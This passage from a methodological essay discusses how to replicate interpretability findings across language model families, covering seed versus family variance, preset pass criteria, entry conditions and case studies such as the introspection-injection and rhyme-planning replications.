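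The main part of RP3 also held clearly. Removing the cross-term reduced interference with all three seeds and beat four controls each time. The comparison of prompt formats was much weaker. Zhu required only a difference in the right direction, and for one seed the confidence interval included zero. Removal had about twice as much effect on plain prompts as on templated ones, compared with 13 times as much on Qwen.

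RP1 is harder to interpret, because the ratio of 1.20 may show only that the rounding error is as uniform on Llama as it was on Qwen. Zhu later repeated the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic, having predicted that Llama would behave like Qwen. The prediction failed, because the ratio between the two task pairs was 1.06 on Llama, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 on Qwen.

The two output ratios barely passed. For task pairs, the three seeds gave 1.59, 1.82 and 1.06. Their average, 1.49, would have failed. Zhu's 1.51 is presumably a ratio of averages. The paper reports that the frozen rule applied to means, so Zhu seems to have followed the plan, but the result depends on whether the seeds are averaged before or after dividing. For formats, the seeds gave 2.82, 1.71 and 1.93, and only one exceeded 2.

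### "Held with reduced margins"

Zhu graded RP1 as "held with reduced margins" and disclosed that the ratios varied between seeds and were far smaller than on Qwen. "Held" follows the rule, and changing the rule after seeing the results would have been worse. But "reduced margins" is too generous for the format effect, because it suggests that the result only came closer to a threshold. The threshold of 2 allowed a roughly twentyfold effect to shrink tenfold, and it shrank almost exactly that much. "Same direction, about a tenth of the size" would have been more informative.

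Elsewhere the paper describes the replication in two incompatible ways. Its introduction claims that the smaller experiments reproduce all three main findings, while its discussion concludes that the mechanism is the same across models but every magnitude varies. The second description fits the Llama results better, though it counts the format effect as part of the mechanism, and the evidence for that effect on Llama is weak.

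Zhu also ran a 54 + 54 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the original family. It has 28 layers, so the interventions could stay at the same layers. Local generation missed the uniformity threshold, with a ratio of 1.301 against a limit of 1.3, and Zhu reported a failure. Zhu applied the thresholds literally to both near misses and narrow passes, which is some evidence that Zhu reported the Llama verdict honestly.

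| Comparison | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output interference, code and safety against code and math | About 2× | 6.3–12.2× | 1.5× |
| Output interference, plain against templated prompts | About 20× | 6.3–7.5× | 2.0× |
| Effect of removing the cross-term, plain against templated prompts | 13× | No measurable effect with template | About 2× |

Zhu calls the strength of the template effect a family trait. The last row partly supports this, since the template greatly reduced the effect of removal in both Qwen models but not in Llama. The output ratios are less convincing, because one rose at least threefold between the two sizes of Qwen while the other fell by about two thirds. With only one Llama model, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining difference is due to the family.

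### When more than the family changes

Switching to a new model family always changes other things too. For example, Llama-3.2-1B differs from Qwen2.5-1.5B in depth, width and tokenizer. Researchers cannot remove those differences, but they can avoid adding more.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write programs that undo changes to an agent's own software. On the first model, gpt-oss-120b, detailed feedback lowered the success rate from 142 to 133 of 143 tasks when the model already had a rich set of commands. On Qwen3.8-27B, feedback raised it from 18 to 21 of 48. The researchers had also cut the number of tasks for Qwen and forced its output into a fixed format, after a pilot without this constraint produced faulty syntax. They acknowledge that the experiment "does not isolate the cause" of the difference. The study concerns behaviour, but the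 same problem could affect any replication that changes the procedure along with the model.

The researchers' own data suggest that the smaller sample was a large part of the problem. On the same 48 tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved 47 without the feedback and 46 with it. The original effect was almost absent from this subset even for the first model, so the replication had little chance of detecting it. The first model also had almost no room to improve, while Qwen had plenty. The researchers ran only Qwen in the replication, but they could have separated the change of format from the change of model by running gpt-oss-120b again on the same 96 tasks with the output constraint.

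Other changes happen by accident. *Not One Belief* (2026) studies models that stick to a wrong answer in conversation. It registered a 15% limit on how often the models corrected themselves when the next message did not contain an answer. In the first replication, Llama did so in 9 of 61 cases, or 14.8%, so one more correction would have crossed the limit. Most of these corrections came from a leaked role header, formatting that marks who is speaking. The researchers then generated new conversations with the right stop tokens, the markers that end a reply, and Llama's highest rate was 15 of 160, or 9.4%. Checking a few raw outputs from the new model before freezing the plan would probably have caught the fault.

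Davis-Stober and colleagues discuss a deeper objection from the philosopher Uljana Feest. She argues that researchers often do not know which conditions are essential to an effect, so they cannot know what to hold constant. Her example is the "Mozart effect", a small improvement in spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. Later work attributed it to the listener's mood and arousal, which need not come from Mozart or even from music. Repeating the experiment with the same sonata would have taught researchers little about whether Mozart was essential.

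In mechanism research, a successful replication on a second model family is easier to interpret than a failed one, because the families differ in several ways at once. An effect that survives a new depth, tokenizer and training recipe does not depend closely on the old ones, but if the effect disappears, any of those changes could be responsible.

### What one more family can establish

Adding seeds to a two-family study looks like a cheap way to strengthen it, but the number of families soon becomes the limit. Suppose the effect varies between families with standard deviation $\sigma_F$, and between seeds within a family with standard deviation $\sigma_S$. With $F$ families and $S$ seeds in each, the variance of the average effect is

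$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{F S}.$$

More seeds reduce only the second term. If $\sigma_F$ is 10 points and $\sigma_S$ is 5, two families with three seeds each give a standard error of 7.4 points. Using 30 seeds in each family lowers it only to 7.1, whereas using four families with three seeds each lowers it to 5.2.

Zhu's three seeds also cover only part of the possible variation, because each is a separate fine-tuning run from the same pretrained Llama. They show how much the adapters vary, but not how the results would change with a Llama pretrained from another seed.

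A simple calculation shows how little a few successes prove about models in general. Suppose a share $p$ of all families show an effect and the tested families are a random sample. The probability that all $n$ tested families show it is $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every family tested shows the effect, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all families that show it is 5% for one family, 22% for two, and 55% for five. To claim that at least 80% of families show the effect, a researcher would need to test 14 families and find it in all of them. Zhu's Llama replication counts as one family. Including Qwen would raise the bound to 22%, but Qwen was not a random draw, because Zhu developed the claims on it.

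The other families are not a random sample either, because researchers choose popular models that they can download and afford to run. Many of these models also share training data. The bound therefore describes an ideal case that real samples don't meet.

However, the bound does not account for reasons to expect a mechanism to recur, such as a shared architecture. After a study of one model, a more pressing question may be whether the effect is specific to that model's family. A single sound success in another family would show that it is not, and a single sound failure would show that not every family has the effect.

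The sign-error study shows how easily a test on only two families can mislead. In all five families that Agarwal and colleagues tested, at least 70% of the wrong signs were decided in the last quarter of the network. Five out of five gives a lower bound of 55% on the share of families where this holds. They then tried to reverse the errors by subtracting a direction from the residual stream. This worked to a useful degree in four families, and in Llama it reversed 13 of 14 new errors of one kind. In Phi-4 it reversed almost none, although the sign was decided just as late. The decision in Phi-4 was spread over about 15 layers, and the margin in favor of the wrong sign was much wider.

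Success in four out of five families lowers the bound to 34%. Steering worked in every family except Phi-4, so if the researchers had studied only two of the five, they would have missed the exception with six of the ten possible pairs.

### Deciding which claims merit the cost

Davis-Stober and colleagues suggest comparing studies that need similar resources by how much we would learn from each. When a theory makes several predictions, testing a new one may be more informative than retesting the first. By this standard, Zhu could have skipped the 16-bit test of uniformity, which the rounding audit had already undermined, and instead tested the claim in the paper's title by removing the cross-term from a collapsed Llama merge.

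The researcher's confidence is a rough guide to how informative a result will be. A yes-or-no test yields the most information on average, 1 bit, when the two outcomes are equally likely. Testing a prediction held with 60% confidence, like RP3, yields an average of 0.97 bits, compared with only 0.29 bits at 95% confidence. Near-certain predictions still belong in the grid when they check that the equipment works, as RP4 did, but there is little point in running a second family just to confirm one.

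Davis-Stober and colleagues give priority to replicating findings that could cause harm if they were false. Suppose a company detects deception from a direction inside one model and plans to use the same method on other developers' models. Testing the method on a second family first is worth a great deal of computing time. If the company will only ever use the detector on the original model, it should spend its budget on testing new prompts on that model instead.

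Some scientists prefer to wait and see whether important results hold up as others build on them. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe this view for computer science, where other laboratories soon improve on a useful method. The approach suits methods better than explanations. Users notice straight away when a method fails on a new model, but a wrong account of how the model works can go uncorrected for years because it causes no visible failure.

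## Setting the criteria for a successful replication in advance

Before running an experiment on a second model family, a researcher has to decide what result will count as a successful replication. Even ordinary data can meet one common definition of success and fail another, so if she chooses afterwards, she can probably find one that her results satisfy.

### Six rules applied to one set of results

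In a hypothetical example, a researcher fine-tunes three copies of a Qwen model that differ only in seed. Removing a group of attention heads lowers their accuracy at copying text by 12 percentage points on average. She repeats the experiment on three copies of a Llama model and gets drops of 1, 3 and 8 points, an average of 4. She knows from earlier work that the effect has a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds in both families, so an average over three seeds has a standard error of $6/\sqrt{3} \approx 3.5$ points.

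The simplest rule requires the effect to have the predicted sign in every seed. The Llama results meet it, but with three seeds, as in Zhu, results would also meet it one time in eight if there were no effect. The rule also misses many real effects. If each seed has a 0.8 probability of showing the true sign, which here corresponds to a true drop of about 5 points, all three seeds show it only 51% of the time.

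A significance rule requires the 95% interval around the new average to lie above zero. The interval runs from −2.8 to 10.8, so the results fail. This rule rarely passes an effect that doesn't exist, but it ignores the size of the original effect. An average drop of 7 points would have passed, though it is little more than half the original drop of 12.

She could instead ask whether the original estimate lies inside the new interval. It doesn't, because 12 is above 10.8. But this rule treats the 12 as exact, although it also came from only three seeds. A *prediction interval* allows for error in both averages:

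$$12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 12 \pm 9.6 .$$

The new average of 4 lies within the prediction interval of 2.4 to 21.6, so the replication passes. Unfortunately, a noisier original study has a wider prediction interval, so the least reliable findings pass this test most easily.

An *equivalence test* checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher sets a margin, say 5 points either side of zero, and concludes that the effect is negligible if the whole 90% interval lies within it. Here the interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7, so she can't conclude that. With three seeds, the interval is 11.4 points wide, so it couldn't fit within the margin's 10-point range wherever it was centred. She would need 13 seeds to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible if it is actually zero.

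*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) reports a null result with a bound of this kind. The study tested whether a language model's written description of itself helps another model make the same choices. On the study's scale, unrelated models score about 0.89 and a model compared with a fresh copy of itself scores 0.979. When the description was in the system prompt, the average gain was below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Giving the other model a list of the first model's answers raised the score to at least 0.955, so the experiment could have detected a gain.

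In 2015, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed the "small telescopes" test, which assesses whether the effect is large enough for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. He set the threshold at the effect size that would have given the original study 33% power, which in the example is 1.52 standard errors, or 5.3 points. The replication fails if its estimate is significantly below this threshold. The Llama average of 4 points is below 5.3, but not significantly, so the results pass.

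The table gives each rule's verdict and its chance of passing for three possible true effects on Llama, taking the original 12 as given.

| Rule | Verdict on 1, 3, 8 | True drop 0 | True drop 6 | True drop 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign in every seed | Pass | 12.5% | 60% | 93% |
| Significantly above zero | Fail | 2.5% | 41% | 93% |
| Original estimate in new interval | Fail | 7% | 59% | 95% |
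| New estimate in prediction interval | Pass | 24% | 85% | 99% |
| Not significantly below the small-telescopes line | Pass | 55% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Equivalent to zero within 5 points | Not shown | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three seeds, the small-telescopes test passes more than half of all absent effects here, because an estimate from so few seeds is rarely significantly below 5.3. Simonsohn recommends that a replication use 2.5 times the original sample size. With eight seeds, the test would reject an absent effect about 80% of the time.

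These figures overstate how well the significance rule works, because researchers rarely know the standard deviation in advance. If she had to estimate it from the same three seeds, the multiplier would rise from 1.96 to 4.30, and the chance of detecting a true 12-point drop would fall from 93% to 47%.

The significance rule seems the best basis for claiming that the effect exists in the second family, provided the plan has enough seeds. The plan should also include an equivalence margin, so that "failed" and "inconclusive" are different verdicts. The invented drops of 1, 3 and 8 would then be classed as inconclusive, which is a fair description of them.

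### Combining several tests

A study with many conditions also needs a rule for combining their results. For *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026), Cacioli trained 45 small networks on speech addressed to children. There were nine conditions, combining three network sizes with three lengths of training, and five seeds in each. Children tend to assume that an object has only one name, so after hearing that one of two objects is a ball, they should expect the other to be something else. A pilot network did the opposite and became more likely to repeat "ball". The plan for the study required every prediction to hold in all nine conditions.

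Cacioli registered the prediction that this repetition effect would appear in all nine cells, and it did. Cacioli also predicted that, in every cell, the effect would grow with each further repetition in more than half of the 25 pairs of test item and seed. This held in eight cells, but the ninth had only 12 such pairs, one too few. Cacioli calls this prediction "partially confirmed", but it failed under the registered criterion.

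The criterion was very strict. If each cell has 90% power and the cells are independent, all nine pass only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of the time. Allowing one miss would have raised this to 77%. The result of 12 out of 25 is also far above chance, since four random values fall in strictly increasing order only 1 time in 24. A more lenient rule would have been reasonable, but Cacioli would have had to choose it before seeing which cell missed.

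The rule for a third prediction was stricter than it appears. Cacioli tested the prediction in each cell with five seeds. The smallest possible $p$-value is then 1/32 (0.031), which requires all five seeds to agree. If one disagrees, $p$ is at least 0.0625. To pass, the prediction therefore had to hold for all five seeds in every cell, 45 networks in total. Even if each network had a 98% chance of going in the predicted direction, the prediction would have passed only 40% of the time. It did pass, which is more impressive than one would think from the reported $p$-values.

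The fourth prediction was that no cell would show the child-like pattern. This follows from the first, because if most pairs in a cell show repetition, most can't show the opposite. Cacioli describes it as a conjunction of the first prediction but still lists it as separately confirmed. Of the four predictions, two succeeded, one narrowly failed, and the fourth was a restatement of the first.

Criteria can overlap less obviously when they use the same data. In the invented example, if there is no effect, a replication passes the sign rule 12.5% of the time and the significance rule 2.5% of the time. It would pass both about 0.3% of the time if the rules were independent, but it actually does so about 2% of the time, because three seeds that all happen to give positive results are also more likely to have a high average. Criteria can also overlap when they use two metrics computed from one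 set of outputs, or neighbouring layers of one network. Babu and colleagues report that 29 of their 30 preregistered predictions held, but readers can't weigh that count without knowing how many of the predictions could have failed separately.

### Requiring a size as well as a sign

In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), the replication had to get both the direction and the size of the effect right. Kwon studied AI agents that often drop qualifications such as "unconfirmed" when they compress their notes. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, these qualifications survived in 30% of cases when they were in a labelled field and 14% when they were in brackets.

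Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and committed to a two-part rule. A sign test across the claims had to be significant, and the average advantage of labelled fields had to be between 8 and 25 points. Labelled fields did better on 38 claims and worse on one, with an average advantage of 15.6 points. The required range applied only to the average, but the whole 95% interval, from 11.4 to 20.0, was also inside it.

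Such a range prevents a replication from passing with only a small fraction of the original effect, as Zhu's twofold threshold for a twentyfold effect nearly allowed. The replication still needs enough data. An earlier version of Kwon's experiment used only ten claims about office work and found an advantage of 3.7 points on the same model. This result would have failed both parts of the rule, even though the larger samples show a clear effect.

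Kwon's replication used one model, but the original experiment also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the advantage was almost identical at 15.3 points. Kwon broke the effect down by testing intermediate ways of writing the notes. Labels helped on both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points. Writing the qualification as a full sentence instead of a clipped phrase added 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet. The Sonnet result would therefore have met a criterion based on the total effect, even though the explanation from Haiku was partly wrong there. Kwon studied behaviour, but a plan for a mechanistic claim has the same problem, so it should set a range for each component it names as well as for the total.

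### Entry conditions

A result from a new model is hard to interpret if the model can't do the task or the measuring tool doesn't work on that model. Researchers can address this by setting an entry condition that a model must meet before its result counts as a successful or failed replication.

Kumar and Najan (2026) set several criteria for a successful replication in advance in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*. Some language models can predict a small neural network's output from a list of its weights. They might calculate the output or rely on statistics of the weights that hint at it. To tell these apart, Kumar and Najan swapped connections in the network's last layer, which changes its outputs but keeps each layer's weight statistics the same. A model that calculates the output should give the new one, while a model that relies on the statistics should repeat the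 old one.

The test is informative only if the shortcut works on the original networks. It did not work in most of the natural settings they tried, and where it did work, almost any other swap had the same effect as theirs. So they built artificial networks in which a simple shortcut gave the right answer about 95% of the time. The language model also had to do clearly better with the weights than without them.

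In a registered replication on 24 new networks, Qwen3.8-27B met this condition, with 100% accuracy when it had the weights and 41% when it didn't. It then gave the new output on 87.5% of the changed inputs and never gave the old one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also met the condition and gave the new output on 77% of the changed inputs. gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, hit the limit on answer length in 51 of 72 prompts and failed the condition. Without the condition, its results would have looked like evidence that the finding does not extend to OpenAI's models.

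The DeepSeek model that Kumar and Najan count as a second family is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it shares Qwen's architecture and much of its training. The only model from a separate line failed the entry condition.

An entry condition can be badly set. In an earlier round, a program that used only the shortcut had to score −0.90 or lower on a scale where −1 means always repeating the old output. It scored −0.872, so the round failed before any language model had run. The shortcut always repeats its old answer, so its score depends on how often that answer was originally right, and the threshold in effect required 95% accuracy. Kumar and Najan left the failure on record, wrote a better criterion, and tested it on networks that did not exist when they wrote it.

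Conditions for including a model should not depend on the outcome under study. Babu and colleagues required models to give valid answers at least 95% of the time and to make the same choice at least 70% of the time when the two options swapped places. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid answers but changed its choice 78% of the time, so its apparent preferences were mostly for an option's position. Excluding it was fair because neither check measured whether self-descriptions help other models. If Babu and colleagues had instead excluded models on which the descriptions did not help, the remaining models would automatically have supported the claim that they do.

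### When the labels decide the verdict

Whether a result meets a numerical threshold also depends on how researchers label each case. In *Not One Belief*, the registered labelling method counted 15 corrections in 160 cases for Llama, which kept it under the 15% limit. The method marked an answer as correct if it contained the right words, so it accepts an answer that mentions the right name only to reject it, and it can miss a correct answer that uses different words.

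The study also had one language model judge every answer, and had a model read the answers on which the judge and the word matcher disagreed. With these labels, Llama's count rose to 24 of 160, or exactly 15%. The registered rule treated 15% or more as a failure, so the finding no longer replicated on Llama. However, under the new labels, 9 of the 24 answers had been correct all along, so they were not corrections. After removing all such cases, the rate was 15 of 149, or 10.1%.

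The replication still officially passes, because the word matcher was the main method in the plan and the judge missed its registered accuracy target. A criterion set in advance should work this way, though following it doesn't make the word matcher more accurate. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing the labelling method on a sample from the new model before fixing the threshold, since models phrase their answers differently.

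The rule also required only that the observed rate be below 15%, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the true rate is below 15%. In the smallest sample, with 61 cases, a model whose true rate was exactly 15% would have passed more than half the time. A later unregistered run with nearly 300 new cases for Llama gave a rate of 11.7%, with an interval from 8.6% to 15.9%. Under a rule based on the interval, that result would have been inconclusive because the interval includes 15%.

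### Whether the introspection finding replicated

Several teams have tried to replicate a finding from Lindsey's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and they disagree about whether it holds in other model families. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. He obtained a direction for a concept such as bread by recording the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then added this direction to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

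A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey used 50 concepts. If each was tested once, a 20% success rate would mean 10 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 34%. The true rate may also be lower, because 20% was the best result from a search over layers and strengths. Because this was the first study of its kind, Lindsey had no reason to specify what result on another model would count as a replication, so later researchers chose their own criteria.

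| Test | Model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Reports a thought, then names it (all trials) | About 20% at best setting |
| Informal test | Llama-3.1-405B | The same | 0 of 400 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama-3.1-405B | Reports a thought (coherent replies) | 4–32%, depending on layer |
| | | Reports and names it (coherent replies) | 1–13% |
| | Qwen3-235B | Reports a thought (coherent replies) | 4–54% |
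| | | Reports and names it (coherent replies) | 1–14% |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Leans towards "yes" more than on factual questions | No difference |
| Singh and colleagues | Three open models | Distinguishes changed activations from odd input | Not reliably |

The informal test and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used the same Llama model but reached opposite conclusions. The informal tester applied Lindsey's full criterion, found no successes, and suspected that something in Anthropic's training made the difference. Lederman and Mahowald described their results as a broad replication. Neither found false alarms when nothing was injected.

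Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of layer. The informal tester followed Lindsey and injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the model, at layer 84 of 126, with further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that the model named the concept correctly most often when it was injected at layer 30, and in only 0.7% of coherent replies when it was injected at layer 80.

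The choice of strengths weakened the informal test further. For one of its two concepts, replies became nonsense above a strength of about 11, and for the other they did so at a lower strength. Three of the five strengths in the main run were above 11, so at most about 160 of the 400 trials were usable. At a success rate of 0.7%, 160 trials would produce no successes about a third of the time. Finding no successes in 400 trials therefore hardly contradicts what Lederman and Mahowald found at similar depths. The two teams may have measured strength on different scales, but the informal tester also tried finer steps around the point where replies became nonsense and still found no successes.

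The small number of concepts matters too; Lederman and Mahowald used 821. If injection works for one concept in five, it will fail for both of two randomly chosen concepts 64% of the time, however often the researcher repeats each one. The tester chose concepts that had worked on Claude rather than choosing at random, but nobody knows whether the same concepts should be easy for Llama.

Lederman and Mahowald calculated their rates only from coherent replies, whereas Lindsey counted all trials, so the gap between their results is wider than it looks. If half the replies at layer 30 were coherent, the 12.9% that named the concept would be about 6% of all trials. Lederman and Mahowald also reported only those strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. An entry condition should not select settings by their outcome, and doing so here makes the reported rates higher than they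 would be across all strengths.

The prompts explain little of this disagreement, because both tests used nearly the same wording. Wording does affect the results on Claude, though. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. In the 2026 version of the paper, Lindsey acknowledges that the results probably depend on the prompt, perhaps strongly.

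The informal tester also stored Llama's weights in 8-bit format so the model would fit on rented hardware. This may have disturbed the activations, but finding out would require comparing the same cells at 8-bit and the original precision.

The finding replicates in Llama-3.1-405B if the criterion is detection. It also replicates, more doubtfully, if the naming rate must fall within Claude's interval of 10% to 34%. Llama's rate is 12.9%, but only among coherent replies at the best layer. The replication would fail if the criterion were relative depth, because Llama's best layer is about a quarter of the way up through its layers.

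Results from a smaller Llama model show how much the verdict on a replication depends on the control. In an early version of *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues reported a 20% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, which looks like an exact replication. In the later version, they asked the model to answer only yes or no and measured the gap between its scores for the two words. Without an injection, the gap was −3.96, a clear "no". The strongest injection in the first layer raised it by 3.19.

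This result supports three different verdicts. The gap was still negative on average, so the model would usually have denied noticing anything. If any rise in the gap counts as detection, the model was right 97% of the time. But the same injections raised the gap by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and the rise on the detection question was no larger. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the apparent success came from a general shift towards "yes".

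Lindsey had also asked Claude unrelated questions during injection and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a shift in the scores for "yes" and "no". If the "yes" score minus the "no" score rises from −10 to −4 on a factual question, the chance of "yes" is still below 2%. The same 6-point rise on a question that starts at −5 raises the chance from under 1% to 73%.

Hahami and colleagues also found a task that a general shift can't solve. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With early-layer injections, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers whose plan included only the yes-or-no criterion would have recorded a failure and missed this ability.

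A later informal study of 14 open models from five families offers a more general explanation based on uncertainty (entropy), in which injection tends to push confident answers, whether "yes" or "no", towards indecision. Averaged over all the models, injection shifted the answer to the detection question no more than the answers to factual questions. But results ranged from −2.8 to +4.1 across models, so the average can't show whether this holds for any one of them. Lederman and Mahowald also found the opposite of a general shift towards "yes" in their two models, where injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple questions whose answer is no.

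Their own explanation is that models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen reported a thought and named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time. Inserting the concept word as the model's own output before the question improved naming more than detection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, correct naming dropped sharply. This suggests that a model often names the right concept because the injection is still pushing it towards that word. If so, Lindsey's criterion would combine a real detection with a word the experimenter supplied.

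Detection alone is also open to doubt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At a layer where this bias was low, it still reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald regard the effect at such layers as real.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) made the test harder by adding trials in which the input text was odd but the activations were untouched. Three open models could not reliably tell these trials from real injections, so they may have noticed an anomaly without any special access to their own states. The paper also mentions a reported success on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with suitable prompting, and a detection rate of 95.5% for a Qwen model trained for the task. The trained model can't count as a replication, because Lindsey's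 claim was about an ability that appears without such training.

A researcher planning another test could settle most of these disputes beforehand. She could choose the layer and strength using one set of concepts, then score the model on 100 others. She could also stop the injection before the reply and count every trial. For detection, she could require the model to report injected thoughts in itself more often than it reports injections in another model. For naming, she could require at least 5 correct concepts out of 100. A model with a true naming rate of 10%, the bottom of Claude's interval, would meet this criterion about 98% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would meet it less than 1% of the time.

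## Telling a failed replication from a limit of scope or a refutation

Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in model A, and another looks for it in model B and doesn't find it. If the original claim was "this happens in model A", the result on B does not contradict it. If the claim was "this happens in all transformers", a single transformer without the mechanism makes it false. If the claim was "this usually happens", each failure makes it less likely without ruling it out.

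Suppose that, before any test, the share of model families with a mechanism is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that the tested families are chosen at random. If the mechanism is found in the first family, the probability that most families have it is 75%. Failing to find it in the second family lowers that probability to 50%, whereas finding it would raise the probability to 87.5%.

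A failure on B can also suggest that the finding on A was noise. Only more data from A can settle that, as the trivia pilot showed. Even if the finding on A is solid, a null result on B does not prove that B lacks the mechanism.

### Two accounts of replication

In *What is replication?* (2020), Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington define a replication as a study for which any result would count as evidence about an earlier claim. A success has to raise confidence in the claim, and a failure has to lower it. If researchers would count a success in the claim's favor but not count a failure against it, the study is only a test of generality. By this definition, whether a study is a replication depends on what people were prepared to conclude before they saw the result.

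*What Is a Replication?*, by the philosopher Edouard Machery and also from 2020, gives a different account. An experiment has several components, such as its subjects, treatments, measurements and setting. Researchers treat some of these as samples from a wider population and others as fixed. A replication draws new samples from the same populations to check whether the result is reliable. A study that changes a fixed component, or samples from a different population, is an extension.

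In most mechanism studies, the prompts are a sample and the model is fixed. Testing new prompts on the same model would therefore be a replication in Machery's sense. Testing a second model family would be an extension, unless the researchers present their model as a sample from a wider class, such as all large transformers. Under both accounts, readers need to know what the original claim was meant to cover.

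Machery would abandon the familiar distinction between direct and conceptual replication. The distinction is weak in practice because researchers tend to count a successful conceptual replication as support for the original claim and blame a failed one on its new design. Tests on a second model family are especially vulnerable to this, because some of the procedure always has to change.

### Instrument or absence

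The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that experiments never test a hypothesis alone. A claim $C$ predicts an effect $E$ only together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, for example that the model can do the task and that the measuring tool works on it:

$$(C \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow E .$$

If $E$ does not appear, at least one of these statements is false, but logic alone cannot identify which.

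*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how misleading a negative result can be. It tests whether a model's activations contain information about a path the model has decided not to take. Google's Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small network of paths and chose one of two first moves. A probe then tried to identify a point on the rejected path from the activations just before the answer. In the pre-registered test, the probe was right about both networks in a matched pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice.

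The probe failed its registered test, but Sion then found that it could hardly identify labels printed in the prompt either. It represented each label by a fixed vector that did not vary with context, so it would probably have missed the rejected path even if the information was there.

Sion built a new probe, redesigned the task and added a *positive control*, a check that the instrument can detect something known to be present. To pass this control, the probe had to pick out a point on the chosen path from twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. In the first run, its accuracy was 40% on the control and 48% on the rejected path, where guessing gives 50%. Sion classified the rejected-path result as inconclusive. With more training data and a layer selected using the control, the probe scored 89% on the control and 52% on the rejected path, with an interval from 48% to 56% for the latter.

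Of the two similar figures, 48% and 52%, only the second is evidence about the model. That evidence is limited, since reading the chosen path may be easier, and Sion treats all the later experiments as exploratory. Sion also warns against explaining away every null result. If a sensitive instrument and an adequate sample find nothing, that has to count against the hypothesis, because otherwise no result could.

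### A rhyme planned in advance

The same problem arises in attempts to replicate a well-known finding about poetry from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by a team at Anthropic led by Lindsey. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this rhyme by *improvisation*, choosing the last word only when it reaches the end of the line. It could also plan, by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads up to it.

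Lindsey's team used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features to stand in for the network's MLPs. Each feature can write into several later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the ending. The team also suppressed both sets of features and injected one for "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

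The team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the plan?* that nobody else can reproduce the experiment, because the model is proprietary.

### Seven combinations of model and transcoder

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the finding on small open models, using one consumer graphics card. The preprint has a single author, who used an AI assistant for some of the drafting and analysis scripts. Jacopin split the original result into three claims:

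- The intervention works at only one position in the text.
- That position is the newline before the line, well ahead of the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active at the newline before the model writes the line.

An intervention that works only when applied just before the rhyme would satisfy the claim about a single position, but it would not be evidence of planning, because it could be pushing the model to output that word next. Evidence of planning has to come from an intervention at the newline.

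Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, publicly available transcoder and rhyme sound, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B and 1.7B). Lindsey's team had started from a finished line and traced back which features contributed to it. No tool could do this for the open transcoders on Jacopin's hardware, so Jacopin instead searched for features that push the output towards rhyming words. Such a search finds features that help to write a word, but it could miss a feature that represents a plan to write it later.

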